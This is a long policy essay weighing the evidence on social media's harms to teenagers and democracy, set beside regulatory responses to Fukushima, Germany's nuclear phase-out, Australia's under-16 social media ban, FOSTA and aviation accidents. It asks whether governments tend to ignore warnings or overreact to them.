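People who call social media under-regulated usually say that governments ignored clear warnings, which is largely right for some harms. Activists told Facebook years in advance that people were using the site to incite hatred in Myanmar, and Instagram measured in its own survey how many young teenagers received sexual advances. The evidence on depression and anxiety, which dominate today's lawsuits and bills, came much later. Good experiments appeared only from around 2020, and they suggest a small average effect. Researchers could have gathered much of this evidence ten years earlier if anyone had funded them.

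### The evidence in 2012

When Facebook reached a billion users in 2012, there were almost no experiments on its psychological effects. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues list the early ones in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. In 2011 researchers had 63 college students look at either their own Facebook profile or a mirror for three minutes, and those who looked at their profile reported higher self-esteem. In 2012 another team asked some of 86 students to post more often than usual for a week, and those students felt less lonely.

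Pediatricians began to warn of "Facebook depression" in 2011, but the evidence was thin, and there was not yet an obvious rise in teenage depression. In the US government's annual survey for 2012, about 9 percent of 12- to 17-year-olds had experienced a major depressive episode in the past year, much the same as in 2005.

Facebook could do research on a much larger scale. In January 2012 it altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether hiding some cheerful or gloomy posts changed the mood of their own posts. The effect was tiny. When the company's researchers published the result in 2014, the public was outraged that Facebook had experimented on people without asking them. The outrage gave companies a reason to publish less.

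### A study that was possible in 2008

The best study of Facebook's early effects, *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), uses data that were complete by the spring of 2008. Starting in 2004, Facebook opened to American colleges in groups, and students needed a college email address to join. The study matches the dates when 775 colleges got access with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey.

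If an index of poor mental health rose by 3 points at a college that got Facebook and by 1 point over the same months at a college still waiting for it, the researchers would attribute the 2-point difference to Facebook. They would treat the 1-point rise as what would have happened anyway. This works only if the index would have changed by the same amount at both colleges without Facebook. The researchers found no sign that the two groups of colleges were on different trends before Facebook arrived.

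Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that this was equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 percent. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits already put them at risk. It was also larger for those who lived off campus or were poorer, which suggests that students felt worse when they compared their lives with what others posted.

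The Facebook of 2004 had no news feed, and its users were college students, so the result is weak evidence about how TikTok affects a 13-year-old. Only about 37 percent of the students invited to take the survey answered it. Still, the study is unusually good evidence because it measures the effect of a whole community joining at once. A public health agency could have commissioned a simpler version in 2008, 14 years before the study appeared, at the cost of a few salaries.

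### The alarm of 2017

By 2017, the share of American teenagers with a recent major depressive episode had risen to 13 percent. The psychologist Jean Twenge blamed smartphones in a widely read *Atlantic* article, noting that the rise began around 2012, when smartphone ownership reached half of Americans.

Timing alone can't show whether social media causes depression. Many other things changed in those years, and researchers can't observe what would have happened in America without Instagram. Following individual teenagers from year to year helps, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Braghieri and colleagues give the example of a breakup, which can make someone depressed and also leave them with more free time to spend online. If the extra scrolling shows up in one survey and the depression in the next, social media will look like the cause. Depression may also lead teenagers to spend more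 time on their phones.

Experiments avoid this problem, but there were still few. In two from 2014, participants browsed Facebook for 20 minutes, and in one of the two, a comparison group read about ocelots instead. The best experiment, published in 2016, involved about 1,100 Danes. Those randomly assigned to quit Facebook for a week reported greater satisfaction with life than those who kept using it. However, they knew they had quit, and may have reported feeling better partly because they expected to.

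In December 2017, Facebook conceded on its blog that people who spend a lot of time passively reading posts often feel worse afterward, though it maintained that talking with friends online was good for them. A fair-minded regulator would then have had strong grounds to demand research, but could not have said how large the harm was or which feature caused it.

### How a small average can hide serious harm

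In 2019 the Oxford psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reexamined three of the surveys behind the alarm, covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain between 2007 and 2016. Analysts of such data can reach quite different results depending on choices such as which questions count as "well-being," so Orben and Przybylski mapped out the defensible choices and reported the results of all of them. According to *Improving Transparency*, the version of the study in Orben's thesis, digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association. Orben thought the association with technology use was probably too small to warrant a change in policy.

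One of the researchers told the Oxford Internet Institute that knowing a teenager's screen time would barely help anyone predict that teenager's well-being. This is true, but a weak predictor can still matter across a population. Explaining 0.4 percent of the variation means a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004). If teenagers are split into lighter and heavier users, the heavier half would then score about 0.13 standard deviations lower on average. If 25 percent of the lighter users fall below some cutoff for poor well-being, about 29 percent of the heavier users would. In a country with 20 million teenagers, that would mean 400,000 more with poor well-being because of technology, if technology is the cause, which these surveys can't show.

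An average also doesn't show who is affected. If 60 of 1,000 users get worse by one standard deviation and the other 940 feel no effect, the average effect is 0.06 standard deviations. The average is the same if all 1,000 get worse by 0.06 standard deviations, but only the first case calls for finding and protecting a vulnerable group.

Survey averages can miss harm to individuals and cannot confirm or rule it out in a particular case. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, killed herself in November 2017. In the six months before, she had liked, saved or shared about 2,100 Instagram posts related to suicide, self-harm or depression. A coroner concluded in 2022 that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way."

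### What happens when people quit

In 2018 Allcott and colleagues ran the first large American trial of leaving Facebook, paying people to stay off it for four weeks before that year's midterm elections. Leaving improved participants' well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. The results came out in 2020, and regulators then had a respectable public experiment they could use.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, run with Meta's help before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. They offered about a quarter $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups had agreed to quit, a difference between them was less likely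 to come from expectation alone.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. This is roughly equivalent to 4 percent of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to feeling happy "often." The Instagram result fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The improvement from leaving Instagram was larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube and may understate the benefit of putting the phone away.

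Reviews that pool smaller trials disagree:

- Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 trials with 5,544 participants. Depression improved by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28.
- Another team pooled trials of complete breaks in *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025). They found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction, and PsyPost reports that four weeks off worked no better than one.
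- The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and got 0.088, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Other researchers split his data by length and found that breaks under a week made people feel worse, perhaps from withdrawal, while longer ones helped.

The largest trial deserves more weight than the pooled small ones. Small trials are more likely to be published if they find an effect, and their participants usually know what result the researchers hope for.

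Advice to use social media less seems to do little for most people. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which researchers asked young adults to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day, and most exceeded the limit. Even those who did cut back felt no better than people who carried on as usual, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. Cutting back may help people who are already struggling. In a trial with 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25, those who cut back to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious, and Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports a possible benefit for a similar group.

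Nearly all these participants were adults. The best evidence on younger teenagers still comes from studies that follow them over time. Researchers in Melbourne tracked nearly 1,200 people from age 9 to 19 and found that heavier use predicted slightly worse mental health a year later, most clearly in girls of 12 and 13 (Xinhua, *Study in Australia links heavy social media use to poorer teen mental*, 2026). A five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents found that compulsive use and depression seemed to worsen each other, but found no such cycle with anxiety (Dolan, *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, 2026).

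### Haidt and his critics

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case against social media in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. Haidt and Rausch update it in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), which they call the case for the prosecution. They conclude that social media is not safe for teenagers today and that it caused much of the rise in mental illness during the 2010s, though they consider the second claim harder to establish.

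Some of the evidence on social media's safety is about heavy users. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one hour. Orben and Przybylski also analyzed the group these teenagers belong to, along with others. Their result seems to contradict the British study because they averaged over light and heavy users, boys and girls, many kinds of screen and many measures of well-being.

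Haidt and Rausch object to this averaging, which they call blending. They point to a 2022 review of 226 studies that found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. This is a good objection, because a product can make people both more anxious and more connected. But the separate correlations still don't show that social media causes depression or anxiety. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

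Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and had found small, inconsistent or no effects. Where social media use and depression were correlated over time, she thought this was because troubled young people use social media more. She also worried that blaming phones would distract from causes such as poverty, violence and isolation.

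Haidt and Rausch reply that the studies Odgers cited don't rule out social media use leading to depression, and that several large recent studies find that use comes first. They add that local explanations fit poorly with a decline in many countries at once. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories. They also cite studies of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived. These studies are better evidence than simple correlations, but broadband also brings games, pornography and late nights, so social media may not be the cause.

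Odgers's strict claim about cause and effect now looks too strong, since causation probably runs in both directions. Her doubts about the size of the effect have held up better. Haidt and Rausch argue that small effects matter, using a well-being scale on which about 7.7 percent of people score low enough to suggest depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in well-being in the trials that Burnell and colleagues pooled, that share would fall by about a third, to 5 percent. This assumes that everyone gains equally and that the gain lasts. With the 0.06 gain from the largest trial, the share would fall by only about a tenth, to about 6.8 percent.

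They also argue that individual trials miss the main harm, because a teenager who quits alone still lives among friends who are always online. This is plausible, but the college study covered whole communities, and its effect of 0.085 was no larger than those in the better individual trials. Neither kind of study would detect a harm that builds up over years of childhood.

Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Haidt and Rausch ask only whether social media is probably unsafe, because they think a false alarm would do little harm beyond making children wait a few years for an account. Their critics doubt that the harm would be so small. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) describes an Australian study of about 100,000 young people in which moderate users generally fared best, and older boys who used no social media fared worse than heavy users. It also describes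 a study that followed about 25,000 English pupils and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. In an American survey cited by Haidt and Rausch, 52 percent of teenagers said that social media made them feel accepted or supported. Mild restrictions would do little harm if the alarm proved false, but a ban could cut some teenagers off from their main source of support.

The evidence on the rise of the 2010s is weaker still. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, but only under strong assumptions. Happier Lives Institute (2026) notes that higher social media use in the United States seems to explain only a small part of its difference from Britain. Official reviewers haven't settled the matter either. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating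 scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent reports on social media and teenagers and found that they shared less than 1 percent of their sources.

### What the companies knew

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. The most quoted finding was that one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image problems worse. The company objected that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems, 22 percent of whom said Instagram helped. The girls could also be wrong about the cause. In a larger internal survey of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37 percent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 percent of all users.

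The survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, later made public is more damaging. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13 percent said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week, and 28 percent said they had witnessed bullying. These are clearly harms, even without a controlled experiment.

However, Haidt and Rausch apply the 13 percent too broadly, to the 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use any platform. They report 5.7 million victims a week, although 13 percent of 39 million is 5.1 million. If about half of the 13 million Americans aged 13 to 15 use Instagram, the survey implies roughly 850,000 victims a week, which is still a very large number.

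Other material comes from lawsuits, where lawyers choose the excerpts. According to filings by American school districts, Meta ran an experiment in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then suppressed the result. Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed, and that participants who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit. New Mexico's complaint against Snap quotes an employee who wrote in 2022 that the company received about 10,000 reports of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) a month.

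Survey results and complaint counts are findings, even when a plaintiff discloses them, but they depend on what users chose to report. A Meta researcher's chat message calling Instagram "a drug" is one employee's opinion. The claim that executives knew of serious harm and hid it was an allegation until 2026, when juries in California and New Mexico largely accepted it. Meta is contesting the verdicts.

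The companies seem to have known only a little more than the public about social media's effect on depression. By 2020 outsiders had published a longer experiment than Project Mercury, with a similar result. The companies' main advantage was their data on direct harms. They knew how often strangers propositioned children and which features made it easy, while outsiders mostly had anecdotes and small surveys.

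### Elections and polarization

In 2012 the evidence about social media's effect on democracy was mostly encouraging. Protesters had just used social media in the Arab uprisings. That September, researchers reported that a voting message Facebook showed to about 61 million Americans on the day of the 2010 congressional elections had produced an estimated 340,000 extra votes. The experiment also showed that a single company could affect turnout across a country, though few people treated it as a warning.

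Views of social media changed after the 2016 election. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that posts by a Russian propaganda operation might have reached 126 million Americans, but that estimate did not measure whether the posts persuaded anyone. A later study of Russian accounts on Twitter found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and it found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

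The strongest evidence comes from experiments around the 2020 US election. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied participants who had agreed to leave the platforms for six weeks. Leaving had little or no effect on their political views, their dislike of the other party or their beliefs about election fraud. It reduced their political participation, mainly online. People who left Facebook also knew less about general news, but may have believed less misinformation.

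In related three-month experiments, researchers gave some users a chronological feed instead of one chosen by an algorithm, and showed others no reshared posts or about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. Each change altered what people read, but none measurably changed how polarized they were. Critics later pointed out that Facebook was running emergency measures against misinformation at the time, so the ordinary feed probably contained less misinformation than usual. Three months is also short, and no experiment on individuals can show how politics would look if nobody had these feeds. In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook had modestly reduced polarization over policy issues.

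In 2022, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues systematically reviewed 496 studies from around the world. They found that digital media tended to go with more political participation and more access to information, especially in autocracies and young democracies. It also tended to go with lower trust in institutions, more populism and more polarization, especially in established democracies. Most of these studies were correlational, but Braghieri and colleagues cite causal research that used the uneven spread of Twitter and the Russian network VK to show that social media increased hate crimes.

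The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that platforms can help people who already hate a group organize against it, but not the claim that Facebook's feed polarized American voters in 2020.

### Myanmar

The most serious case of that kind was in Myanmar, where many people used the internet mainly through Facebook. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a "useful instrument" for those spreading hatred, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission didn't estimate how much of the violence Facebook caused, and asked for an independent investigation of that question. In November 2018 Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform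 to incite violence.

In Myanmar, the warnings about Facebook were early, specific and correct. Researchers and local groups began telling Facebook staff about harmful posts in 2013. The next year, a false rape accusation spread on the site before deadly riots in Mandalay. Yet Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

Facebook was mainly responsible for missing the warning in Myanmar, and better national regulation would not necessarily have helped. The country's army was spreading propaganda on Facebook, so its government did not want to prevent it, and American officials had little authority over what a company did there.

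### What each date would have justified

Governments failed to gather proof of whether social media caused depression and anxiety. They could have paid for the college study in 2008 and for large trials soon after, but left the research to academics who could find the money and the data. As late as July 2026, the British government was publishing interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds who had tried restrictions such as a limit of 15 minutes a day (Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026)). Companies had enough evidence of sexual approaches to children and of incitement in Myanmar, but responded too slowly. Governments shared the blame for the slow response to sexual approaches to children, because they never required companies to report what they knew.

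Several modest measures would have been reasonable on the evidence of the time:

| Year | Measures |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Public money for large studies; secure access to company data for approved researchers; default settings that stop unknown adults from messaging children |
| 2017 | Regular company reports on how often children meet sexual advances, bullying and self-harm posts; tighter limits on recommending self-harm posts to minors; enough reviewers who speak the local language in countries at risk of ethnic violence |
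| 2021 | Disclosure of internal safety research; independent audits; nighttime notifications off by default for minors |
| 2026 | Limits on autoplay and endless scrolling for minors, with a date for reviewing whether they work |

Each of the measures for 2012 can be justified without believing that Facebook causes depression. They would have been cheap, easy to reverse and useful even if the platforms had turned out to be harmless. The limits on recommending self-harm posts would have been the hardest to defend in US courts because of the First Amendment.

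As of 2026, the evidence still doesn't show whether a ban on accounts for younger teenagers, such as Australia's, does more good than harm, or which features matter most. A government could find out by introducing a limit in some regions a year before others and comparing the teenagers in each, as Braghieri and colleagues compared students at different colleges.

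## How neglected risks lead to hurried rules

Governments can under-regulate a technology and then over-regulate it. They ignore a risk for years until an accident or scandal exposes it. Then they write rules quickly, while the public is angry and before anyone has worked out which rules would help. Japan did this with nuclear power, and some governments may now be doing it with social media.

### The warnings at Fukushima

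Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) began building the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's northeast coast in 1967. Its first four reactors stood about 10 meters above the sea, which seemed high enough at the time. In 2002 a government panel warned that a large earthquake anywhere along the offshore trench could cause a tsunami. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the plant. Managers asked for more research and built no new defenses.

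The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), based on a parliamentary inquiry that interviewed 1,167 people, found that both TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA gave TEPCO no specific instructions to prevent this.

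On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the pumps that cooled it needed electricity. A tsunami then flooded the backup generators. Three reactor cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings.

The inquiry called the accident "manmade" and blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator, NISA, had come to serve the industry it oversaw. NISA had told power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, an arrangement the United States had abandoned in 1974. TEPCO postponed the deadline for an earthquake safety review from 2009 to 2016 on its own. The companies lobbied against backfits because they feared interruptions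 and lawsuits. Japan therefore avoided many of the costs that American utilities complained about, but also lacked some of the protection. The inquiry thought the accident might have been prevented if Japan had adopted measures that the NRC ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Four major inquiries examined the Fukushima disaster, and *Lessons From Fukushima* reports that the bodies running them each expected the others to be biased. But the parliamentary inquiry supported its charge of collusion with documents that NISA handed over only when legally compelled to.

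Hindsight may make the warnings look clearer than they were. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government did not owe evacuees damages, because the actual tsunami was so much larger than the predicted one that a seawall based on the prediction would probably have failed. But watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have been cheap and helped against waves of many heights.

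### The closures in Japan

The emergency response was improvised. About 150,000 people left their homes, some for places with higher radiation, and seriously ill patients died while being moved. Officials have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the strain of the disaster and displacement, and one death to radiation.

Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied nearly 30 percent of its electricity. Each had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the Fukushima accident officials would not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running, though no law had ordered them all to close. In 2013 a new, more independent regulator issued rules that required both old and new plants to have defenses against tsunamis and long power failures.

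These rules addressed what had gone wrong. Most of the cost came from keeping nearly every reactor idle while the regulator reviewed them and while courts and local governments objected. The first restart under the new rules was in August 2015, and only 14 reactors had returned to service by the end of 2025. The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) contrasts two approaches to regulation. In the "homework style," a plant counts as safe once its operator has completed the tasks the regulator set. The alternative is to set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the operator decide how to meet it. A regulator can set tasks quickly after a disaster, but those tasks cover only the dangers it has thought of.

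Utilities replaced the lost power with imported gas, oil and coal, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions but much less in others. In a study first released in 2019, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used this difference to compare electricity use and deaths in 21 large cities before and after the increases, accounting for the weather. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

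The researchers estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. The 21 cities held 28 percent of Japan's population, so the same death rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths, more than the official count of deaths from displacement.

The study leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, so it may understate the harm. But expensive imported fuel and the yen's fall after 2012 contributed to the high prices along with the closures. The government also urged people to save electricity, which could have led some to turn down their heating whatever the price.

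Closing the reactors did prevent some risk. Japan had accumulated roughly 1,500 reactor-years of operation with one disaster on this scale. Suppose each of 50 remaining reactors had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of another accident costing $200 billion:

expected cost avoided = 50 × 0.001 × $200 billion = $10 billion a year

The Japanese government estimated that the extra fuel alone cost 3.6 trillion yen, or about $36 billion, in fiscal 2013. A few months' pause to inspect the plants and install emergency generators would have been easy to defend, but a shutdown lasting years was probably over-regulation.

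### The closures in Germany

Germany reacted even faster. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. Parliament made those closures permanent that summer and set closing dates for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

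*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. They concluded that nobody could justify the phase-out without greatly overestimating the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

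A 2019 draft by Jarvis and colleagues estimated a higher cost, about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it due to deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the draft's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Dividing 70 percent of $12 billion by 1,100 gives about $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life.

Researchers estimate these deaths, rather than counting them directly, by multiplying a small rise in pollution by a risk taken from other studies. The linear no-threshold model is used to estimate deaths from radiation in much the same way. The method is better supported for air pollution, because the evidence of harm from everyday levels of it is much stronger than the evidence of harm from very low doses of radiation.

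A further criticism of the comparison is that many of the reactors might have closed without Fukushima, because an earlier German government had agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power by about the early 2020s. Supporters of the phase-out also say it encouraged investment in wind and solar power, though Germany had subsidized both since 2000, and new wind farms could have replaced coal plants instead of reactors. The haste also cost the government about €2.4 billion, which it agreed in 2021 to pay utilities after the courts found that it had not compensated them properly.

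Nuclear power is therefore an example of both errors. Japan regulated it too weakly before 2011 and too strictly afterward, while the United States probably imposed some rules that cost more than they were worth.

### Australia's age limit

In 2024, newspapers and bereaved parents campaigned for Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. No single disaster preceded the ban. The premier of South Australia, an early supporter, said he took up the issue after his wife read Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*.

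Australia's national government introduced its bill on November 21, 2024, and Parliament passed it about a week later. A Senate committee gave the public one day to comment and received about 15,000 submissions. The news site Capital Brief called the consultation "harried." The government's own trial of age-checking technology did not report until the following year.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect on December 10, 2025. It covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit. Their main duty is to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts, according to eSafety's *Notice requiring you to provide information* (2025), a letter that Australia's online safety regulator sent to the streaming site Kick on December 11. Children and parents face no penalties, as CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline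 in under-16 social media account ownership* notes. Platforms initially faced fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

By mid-December, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. That number overstates the effect. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or unused.

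A better measure comes from eSafety's *Early days, early insights*, the first report of a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and their parents. It compares children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban with the same group three to four months after it began:

| | Before the ban | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
| Used a restricted platform | 86% | 81% |
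| Used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |
| Parents unaware of their child's use | About 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |

About half the children who kept accounts said the platform had never checked their age. Few had needed a trick such as borrowing someone's ID. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by the regulator eSafety, found that some platforms let children repeat the same age test until they passed.

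A smaller study from the University of Newcastle, in Australia, found more evasion. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that the study followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban. Between 15 and 19 percent of the adolescents reported using fake accounts. Daily use fell slightly at ages 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. The ban may have had a small effect, but teenagers also tend to use social media more as they get older, and the groups were small.

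Neither study shows whether the ban improves wellbeing. eSafety found little change in sports, time with friends, or signs of compulsive use such as losing sleep, but most of the children still had access to social media. Suppose leaving social media improves a child's wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations, the gain adults had from leaving Facebook in the largest trial. If 10 percent of children leave, the average gain across all children is 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006 standard deviations, far too small for a survey of 4,000 to detect. Because the ban is national, there is also no similar group of Australian children outside it to compare against.

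The Australian government has responded to weak compliance with its social media ban for minors by toughening enforcement. It raised the maximum fine to 109.2 million Australian dollars and gave the regulator power to question platforms' employees, according to 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview with the communications minister. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the government plans to sue the owners of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

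### Objections and imitators

Opponents have taken the ban to Australia's highest court. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) describes two cases heard in November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit also raises privacy concerns and says its platform does not belong in the same category as the others. Its lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate," according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

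The privacy objection applies to adults too, because a platform can't identify children without estimating or checking the ages of other users. The law limits the intrusion by forbidding platforms to make government ID the only way to prove age and by requiring them to destroy the information they collect for age checks. The speech objection is weaker for children who can still read public posts without an account, but they can't reply or organize. Viewing without an account can also be less safe, because the platform may not know that the viewer is a child and so may not apply its protective settings.

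Other governments acted before Australia's ban had produced results. Denmark and Malaysia announced similar plans before it took effect. Xinhua reports that by June 2026, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had also moved toward similar laws. At that point, the best evidence on the Australian ban covered three months, during which most children kept their access to social media.

The ban was hurried, but it is too early to call it over-regulation. Its benefits and harms have probably both been small so far, and the law requires an independent review within two years of taking effect. Australia has also adopted narrower rules. A 2026 law lets the regulator order the removal or blocking of apps and websites made or used mainly to create fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

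### FOSTA

The 2018 American law on sex trafficking, known as FOSTA, followed a similar course. For years, victims complained that pimps were advertising children on the classified site Backpage. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the site. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited ads to hide signs that the people in them were minors. Congress responded by exposing websites to liability for promoting prostitution as well as for trafficking, and the Senate passed the bill by 97 votes to 2.

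Federal agents seized Backpage five days before President Trump signed the law, on charges that did not depend on it. The GAO later found that the market for commercial sex ads had scattered, with some sites moving abroad, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence. In a 2020 survey of 98 sex workers by the group Hacking//Hustling, 72 percent said their finances had become less stable since the law, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and self-selected, so these percentages may not hold for sex workers in general. Backpage's closure also contributed to the losses. Still, a narrower law aimed at sites that knowingly helped traffickers would have been less likely to make lawful sites close their personal ads.

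### When an accident leads to good rules

Regulators do not always overreact to accidents. In 1983 a fire broke out near a lavatory on an Air Canada flight, and 23 people died after the plane landed because they could not get out in time. Over the next few years the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required lavatory smoke detectors, lights near the floor to guide people through smoke, and seat cushions that burn more slowly. The FAA could respond this way because it had already been setting fire to test cabins. Those experiments suggested that slower-burning cushions would give passengers at least 40 more seconds to escape.

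A later crash led to both a well-aimed rule and a poor one. In 2009 a Colgan Air plane stalled and crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. Investigators found that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning and that both pilots were probably tired. The FAA tightened its limits on pilots' working hours. Congress also required most new airline copilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250, although both Colgan pilots had more than 2,000.

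Aviation has several advantages over the other cases. Crash investigators work for an agency that neither promotes airlines nor writes the rules. Flight recorders usually show what happened, and pilots can report near misses confidentially, so regulators learn from events in which nobody dies. Grounding every airliner would strand millions of voters the same day, whereas the deaths caused by closing a reactor are spread out and anonymous. Social media has no equivalent of a flight recorder, and its harms to mental health have many possible causes.

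Aviation regulators can miss warnings. The FAA let Boeing's 737 MAX keep flying after a crash in 2018, and a second crash killed 157 people five months later. Regulators then grounded only that model.

### Whether early capacity prevents panic

The aviation record suggests that a government is less likely to panic if it already has people who can investigate a problem, data from before the accident, and the power to order a specific fix. The American response to Fukushima supports this. The NRC had spare pumps and emergency procedures to build on. In 2012 it ordered plants to add portable equipment and better gauges for their spent-fuel pools, but it did not order any plant to close.

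Germany is evidence against the idea that neglected risks lead to hurried rules. It had a capable regulator, and in May 2011 its expert reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. The government closed reactors anyway, after decades of public opposition to nuclear power and a bad result in a state election held two weeks after the tsunami.

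Australia is another partial counterexample. It created an online safety commissioner, eSafety, in 2015, long before most countries had one, but still passed its social media age limit in about a week. These few cases therefore show only that building some expertise early makes a measured response possible, since politicians can ignore the experts they have. That expertise can also help a government correct a hurried law. eSafety surveyed thousands of children before the age limit took effect, so Australians could learn within months that many platforms had never checked a child's age.

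## Which error is more common, and what predicts it

Nobody knows which error is more common. Missed warnings are better documented, partly because researchers can count sick people but not products that nobody made. Studies that look beyond famous cases find plenty of both errors. In drug approval, where researchers have measured both, a single standard of proof appears to be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.
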